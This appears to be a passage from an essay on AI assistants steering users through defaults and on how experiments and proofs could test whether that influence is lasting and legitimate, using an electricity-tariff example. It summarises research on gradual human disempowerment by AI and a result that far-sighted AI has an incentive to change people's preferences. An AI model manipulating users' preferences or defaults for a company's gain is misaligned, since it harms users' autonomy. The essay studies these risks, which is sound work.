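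### What if the influence works too well?

Lasting cooperation without coercion could itself be a concern. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville described a new kind of despotism that democratic nations might come to accept. A power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" would look after people's comforts and settle their affairs for them. It would rarely need force, but people would gradually lose the habit of running their own lives. He thought electing this power every few years would not solve the problem, because people who had lost that habit would be poor judges of who should govern them.

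Tocqueville saw local government and voluntary associations as a defence, because people learned to govern themselves by taking part. An assistant that quietly spread out everyone's electricity use would spare the neighbours a dull meeting. If assistants also handled the school run, the shared garden and the stairwell repairs, the neighbours might never learn to settle a disagreement. But many people would gladly skip the meeting and spend the evening on a cause they had chosen, so the harm depends on how much of their common life they hand over to assistants.

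In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to whole societies, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and companies need staff, so ordinary people have influence even when they don't vote or strike.

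If AI does the work that people do now, people's influence shrinks. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and the winners can use their money to shape politics and public opinion. This can happen without threats and without any AI seeking power. Each step can be a sensible choice by a customer, manager or minister, and people may get richer for a while. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control over its future, even if each AI system obeys its designers.

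One objection is that people can have influence for reasons other than being useful. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote, own property and have a strong voice in many democracies. Norway earns a great deal from oil, yet its government remains accountable to its citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. These examples show that good institutions can survive when a government needs some of its people less, but they are weaker evidence about a government that needs hardly any of them.

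Another objection is that people with capable, loyal assistants would foresee the danger and could use the assistants to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to spread into politics and culture, which would make this harder. Organising is also a public goods problem, because a country or company that holds back bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. Still, governments have limited profitable technologies before, and voters can act while they still have power. Harmless-looking choices could plausibly add up to a disaster, but the argument doesn't show how likely this is.

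### Koralus's decentralised alternative

One response to the risk of a few AI systems steering everyone is to spread control among the people who use them. Koralus's models for this are science and markets, where no central office decides what scientists should believe or what bread should cost. He thinks the ability to correct mistakes matters more in the long run than whether today's answers are right. Even a good default can weaken that ability. If nearly everyone's pension goes into the same kind of fund by default, few savers will be prepared when that fund stops being a sensible choice.

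Koralus wants AI to help people reach judgments that would survive further relevant questions. Suppose a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables, and would still choose them after thinking it over. A banner showing today's most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders that. The banner may be accurate, but it has moved him away from a choice he would have stood by. A Socratic assistant would instead raise the questions that matter to him.

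The questions would come from communities that users choose to join. For example, a tenants' association might keep its own list of questions to ask before signing an electricity contract. Users would control their assistant's settings, and neither its developer nor a government could change them without the user's permission. Conversations would be private enough to protect freedom of thought. Assistants and lists of questions would compete in an open market, and users could replace individual parts without starting again.

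This design would make it easier to leave a bad influencer, which is one of the protections in Thompson's model, and would give people some of the practice in self-government that Tocqueville valued. But Koralus hasn't tested the design, and it doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. A household could answer every question carefully and still decide to leave it to the neighbours to charge their cars later. Some players in the flood game reasoned similarly, working out how little they could give while the group still reached its target. If the neighbours wanted the arrangement to last, they might use their assistants to draft a rule with a small penalty and then vote on it. The arrangement would then rely on a threat, but the neighbours would have agreed to it and could repeal it.

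## What observations would support or refute the claim?

A year after the renewals, 832 of the 1,000 households could be on the fixed tariff, which the assistant had made the default. This wouldn't prove that the company's influence works, lasts and has its customers' approval, because those households might have picked the fixed tariff anyway, and hundreds of them may not know which tariff they have. To find out, somebody would have to change the default, or something else about the choice, and see what happens.

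### Seven tests

It is best to decide beforehand which result would count against the claim. Otherwise a company can present high retention as proof that users are satisfied and low retention as proof that they are free to leave.

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it | Part of the claim it reaches | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the default | Many choices change, though both options stay open | Few choices change | Influence | Which option people prefer |
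| Remove the default | Most people choose the same option again | Choices return to what they would have been | Persistence | Whether habit or preference explains it |
| Disclose the default and who profits | The effect survives among people who read the notice | The effect disappears, or people leave | Influence; one condition of legitimacy | Whether the company had the right to set it |
| Let people try the alternative, then choose | Most go back to the default option | Many stay with the alternative | Persistence | Whether the trial informed people or changed their tastes |
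| Vary the cost of leaving | Few more people leave when leaving is easy | Many more leave | Influence without penalties; persistence | What people who never look would want |
| Track the spread of choices | Enough people keep taking part, though some opt out | Participation collapses, or variety shrinks without better decisions | Collective stability | Whether people converged through learning or steering |
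| Ask again a year later | Informed people would make the same choice | People regret it or never knew about it | Persistence; one condition of legitimacy | Whether the influence changed the standards they judge by |

None of these tests detects coercion directly. Whether customers are coerced depends on the terms of the contract and what they are entitled to, so legal analysis might reveal more about it than statistical analysis.

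Flipping the default changes what AI agents choose, as it does with people. *The Default Trap* (2026) reports an experiment with agents handling retail and airline tasks. Reversing the order of an account list reduced the share of runs in which the agents picked a particular option by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the task and the model. Agents given an explicit priority followed it almost perfectly in either order.

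The same experiment shows that removing an influence can give a misleading measure of its effect. With the list in its original order, one model picked option A in 96.7% of retail runs without any instruction, so removing an instruction to pick A changed only 3.3% of its choices. When the list was reversed, the model never picked A without the instruction, so removing it changed every choice. When a company removes a default, the result likewise depends on what remains, even if that is only the order of the options.

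Asking people whether they feel free is a poor substitute for these tests. In an experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), pre-selecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people chose it, and obstructing the "Agree" option raised those odds about two and a half times. Yet obstruction made people report very slightly more control over the decision, a pattern also found in an earlier experiment.

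Records of what people chose can also mislead if they include outcomes set by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines how websites opt out of having their content used to train AI. Defaults set by the websites' service providers account for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, and it is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as the owner's decision. The paper recommends that authorities report these defaults separately from individual opt-outs. An electricity company could likewise report households that clicked separately from those that never replied.

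Results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of TikTok's recommendations, which took about nine person-months. The situation had changed significantly after three years, and small differences in how users were simulated also affected the results. A test of an assistant that its developer updates every month therefore needs repeating.

An experiment alone cannot settle whether a default is legitimate, but it can refute a factual premise, for example by showing that customers who supposedly agreed to a default had never heard of it. Even if every customer knew about the default and liked it, we would still need an argument that the company had the standing to set it. A useful first step, which Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) propose for educational software in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, is to state who can start,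 veto or override each decision. They also warn against treating engagement, or a choice at one moment, as evidence of lasting control. For the renewals, we would record whether a household can veto a change to its default, and only then measure how many households keep it.

### Which tariff would people prefer?

With some extra assumptions, flipping the default can also help show which tariff households prefer. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) develops a method that compares two groups with opposite defaults and requires only one observation per person.

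In the switching model, 83.2% of households end up on the fixed tariff when it is the default, and 39.2% do when the variable tariff is the default. Households that switch to the fixed tariff would presumably also have kept it as the default, so 39.2% choose fixed either way. By the same reasoning, the 16.8% that leave a fixed default choose variable either way. These consistent choosers make up 56% of households, and 70% of them (39.2/56) prefer the fixed tariff. The other 44% of households take whichever tariff is the default.

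This reasoning depends on four assumptions:

1. The default does not change which tariff a household would rather have.
2. The two groups are alike, which random assignment ensures on average.
3. Households that would choose the same tariff under either default really prefer it.
4. No household picks a tariff only when it is not the default.

The first assumption is doubtful for an AI assistant, because people may take its default as expert advice and change their minds about what suits them. The third fails if people in both groups make the same mistake. For example, if households exaggerate the danger of a price spike, many will choose the fixed tariff under either default, and researchers using this method will mistake that fear for a preference.

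Even if all four assumptions hold, the 70% applies only to the consistent choosers. Among all households, the share that prefers the fixed tariff could be from 39.2%, if none of the default followers prefer it, to 83.2%, if all of them do. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to 22.4% to 100%.

We can estimate a single figure for everybody only by assuming that default followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers. The switching model makes this assumption, so the method correctly returns 70%. But suppose that people in small flats tend to ignore renewal messages and also prefer the variable tariff, because a price spike would cost them little. If only 20% of default followers prefer the fixed tariff, the true share is 39.2 + 0.2 × 44, or 48%. Most households would then prefer the variable tariff, but the company would observe the same 83.2% and 39.2% as before and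 still estimate 70%.

In their 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that began automatically enrolling new staff in its pension plan in April 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% when staff had to sign up and 85.9% when they had to opt out. So 63.2% of employees chose consistently, whatever the default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Groups with more consistent choosers also liked the plan more, which suggests that default followers were less keen on it. After adjusting for age, pay, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to enrol. A model in which people ignore choices that matter little to them gave 69%.

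A company can learn more by prompting a random group of households to pay attention, for example with a second reminder. Suppose the reminder reduces the share of default followers from 44% to 28%. Under the variable default, the share on the fixed tariff rises from 39.2% to 42.4%. Under the fixed default, the share on the variable tariff rises from 16.8% to 29.6%. The reminder has turned 16% of households into consistent choosers, and 3.2/16, or 20%, of those prefer the fixed tariff. The company would then have good reason to doubt its 70% estimate, though it still wouldn't know what the remaining 28% want.

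*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2018) proves that if someone always picks whichever of two options is the default, no number of observations of her choices can show which default is better for her. For example, watching an inattentive household through 20 renewals would show that it is inattentive, but not which default it would be better off with.

Limited search is easier to deal with. Suppose a customer looks at a second page of results only when nothing on the first is available. With tariffs A and B on the first page and C and D on the second, she picks A over B, and C over D when she has to turn the page. With A and D on the first page, she picks A over D, and C over B on the second. She has chosen both A and C over B and D, so they are her two favourites and belong on the first page. Benkert and Netzer showed in a 2015 working paper that two or three such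 arrangements are always enough if the researcher already knows that the customer searches this way.

### How far can a company move its users?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how much influence a company has over the people who use its service. Let *d*₁(*f*) be the expected difference between what the first user does now and what she would do if the company made some change *f*, and so on for all *n* users. The company's performative power is the largest average difference that it could cause with any change available to it:

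*P* = maximum over *f* of (*d*₁(*f*) + *d*₂(*f*) + … + *d*ₙ(*f*)) / *n*

For the electricity contracts, we can count a difference of 1 for each household whose tariff changes and 0 for the rest. Switching the default from fixed to variable moves 440 of the 1,000 households, so *P* is at least 0.44. If the company could also raise the cost of switching tariffs from €20 to €60, it would move 636, and *P* would be at least 0.636. The measure therefore depends on which changes we consider. Each tested change gives a minimum for *P*, since the company may have a more effective one that nobody has tried.

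Performative power covers what a company could do, so it can reveal influence that the company has never used. Pettit's objection to domination concerns this kind of power. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can also assess past conduct. But the measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since an accurate warning might influence more households than any trick would.

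*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied the idea to web search. The question came from a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival shopping services down the results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The researchers had no access to Google's software, so they built a browser extension that changed the results page before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid adverts or shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding them. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and users in an early test didn't seem to notice them.

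Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. When moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On pages where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower with adverts and boxes present than when it was first without them. These pages made up 3.2% of the data.

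These effects are much larger than the one in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, where putting sponsored books at the top of a search page made almost no difference. People choosing a book to keep may look further down a page than people who want a quick answer. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also recruited volunteers from their own contacts, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. And they had to assume that altering one search didn't affect how people behaved in the next. If Google reversed its results every day, people might learn to scroll down or use another search engine, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the effects would last.

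### A study of the renewal assistant

One study could combine most of the seven tests. Suppose that an electricity company lets university researchers randomly assign customers, who have agreed to take part in a study of contract renewals, to one of six versions of the assistant:

- **Active choice:** The assistant sets no default and shows the two tariffs in random order. Households that never reply go onto a monthly contract at last year's tariff.
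- **Fixed default:** Households that do nothing get the fixed tariff.
- **Variable default:** Households that do nothing get the variable tariff, which earns the company more.
- **Disclosed default:** The variable tariff is the default, and the message states how much more the company earns from it.
- **Easy exit:** The variable tariff is the default, but the household can switch with one tap in the message.
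- **Trial:** The household gets the fixed tariff for six winter months. It then has to choose, after seeing what each tariff would have cost.

The assistant should use the same model, instructions and descriptions of the tariffs in all six groups. Otherwise, a persuasive conversation could have more effect than the default. The study would test only defaults, and researchers would need more groups to test framing or incentives.

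The main outcome would be the share of households on the variable tariff after 12 months, according to the company's records. The main comparison would be between the variable default with and without disclosure. The switching model predicts that 60.8% of households will have the variable tariff without disclosure, so the researchers might want to be able to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of people needed in each group is:

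*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

If half the participants might drop out, the study needs to recruit 770 per group, or 4,620 in total. Detecting a smaller fall of 5 points, close to the estimated effect of the labels in the bookshop, would take about 1,530 per group before allowing for dropouts. If the researchers gave equal weight to all five comparisons with the variable default, a standard correction would raise the number needed per group, before dropouts, from 385 to about 570.

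A statistically insignificant result would not by itself show that the default survives disclosure. With 385 households in each group and no observed difference, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. The researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points but not one of 5, so they should state in advance how large a fall would matter.

Other outcomes would help explain the main one. The researchers could record whether each household opened the message, knows which tariff it has, and paid more than it would have on the other tariff. They could also calculate the effective number of tariffs in each group and test whether people can still compare tariffs without the assistant. To test collective stability, they would also need to include a shared arrangement, such as charging cars outside the evening peak, and assign whole neighbourhoods instead of single households.

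The follow-up would last three years:

1. **Month 0:** Each household renews with its assigned version.
2. **Month 12:** Households renew again, with the default unchanged in the groups that have one. This shows whether the same households miss the message twice.
3. **Month 13:** Everyone learns what each tariff would have cost and what the company earns from it, and then chooses again without a default.
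4. **Months 24 and 36:** Everyone renews without a default, and the records show what remains of the original differences.

The choice households make in month 13 matters most. If most of those on the variable default keep that tariff after seeing the figures, the default has probably not trapped many of them. If they switch and say they never knew which tariff they had, their year on it does not show whether they accepted it.

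Recruiting twice as many people makes up for lost precision, but not for bias. If half of the households answer the month-13 questions and 80% of those are content, the true share among all households could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The contract records avoid this problem for households that stay with the company. The researchers should count households that leave as a separate outcome, because leaving may be a reaction to the default.

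An independent panel should review the results after three months and again after a year. It could stop a version early if households given that version were paying at least €50 a year more on average than those making an active choice, and if the evidence met a strict threshold, such as a 0.1% risk of a false alarm. The company would then refund the difference. The panel shouldn't end the study early because a default looks successful, since the study tests whether the default's influence lasts. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, there would be at least one false alarm about 14% of the time.

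The remaining details could follow the search-engine experiment. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) set out the groups and calculations before the researchers collected the final data, and its planned tables were filled with simulated numbers. The researchers told people making an active choice that "whether you change it or not is up to you", so that nobody would switch just to please them. They also gave a placebo survey to the groups that didn't need a second one, and paid $10 of the $25 fee only to people who kept the extension for two months. The public registration, *Default Effects in Web Search* (Allcott, 2024), kept the design hidden until the study was over so that participants wouldn't learn it. A study of disclosure would also need to hide its design at first, then explain it fully afterward.

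### What would a proof have to show?

Mathematics can also test general versions of the claim. A proof would have to state what the AI may do and how people respond, then show that influence lasts without threats in every case that meets those conditions. A single counterexample would refute the claim, but only if it meets the same conditions. For instance, a model in which the AI threatens people cannot refute a claim about influence without threats.

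*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the claim that variety will last as long as every option remains available. In its model, each recommendation moves users' tastes towards things they like and away from things they dislike, while creators adjust their work to please the people who see it. Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, and nobody changes too quickly, then everyone almost certainly ends up in one group with the same tastes or in two groups with opposite tastes.

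The proof shows that some sequence of recommendations leads to this outcome from almost any starting point, and that the outcome cannot then be reversed. The sequence always has some chance of occurring, so it eventually will, but this could take a very long time. With 1,000 users and a minimum chance of 1% for each recommendation, the proof guarantees only that each step of the sequence has a probability of at least 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Simulations by Lin and colleagues are better evidence that polarisation can happen in practice, though they too assume that people move away from what they dislike.

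Variety can survive in the model if the platform shows each user fewer creators. With 100 creators and only the 10 most relevant available to each user, 10 separate groups can last forever. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reaches a related result with different mathematics. Recommending things at random makes everyone's tastes converge on the same point, while recommending favourites aggressively sorts people into groups around particular items. Both models refute the idea that keeping every option available is enough to protect variety, though neither shows that real platforms destroy it.

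A theorem by Hardt and colleagues is more favourable to the claim. In their model, people adapt to a company's rules to get something from it, much as video makers adapt to a ranking. The company's performative power over them depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives, and is greatest when it can set different rules for each person. If two companies offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better deal, each company's performative power falls to zero, counting only rule changes that wouldn't lose it money. This supports the idea that being able to leave protects people. But the theorem assumes that everyone compares the companies and can switch freely, so it doesn't cover the household that never opens its messages.

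Theory can also identify when an AI has an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without the AI. They also generalize Bob's case in a simple model where one action permanently changes a person's preferences. They prove that if the AI can achieve a higher long-run average of satisfaction after changing the person than it could otherwise, changing the person is its best strategy whenever it plans far enough ahead. This result is about incentives, so it doesn't show that any particular assistant behaves this way.

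Even proving that an assistant is never worse than inaction, by any preferences its user might come to have, would not settle whether its influence is legitimate. Suppose a household would pay an expensive emergency rate if its contract ran out. An assistant that renewed the contract on either of two cheaper tariffs would then meet this standard, even if the company chose the tariff that earned it more.
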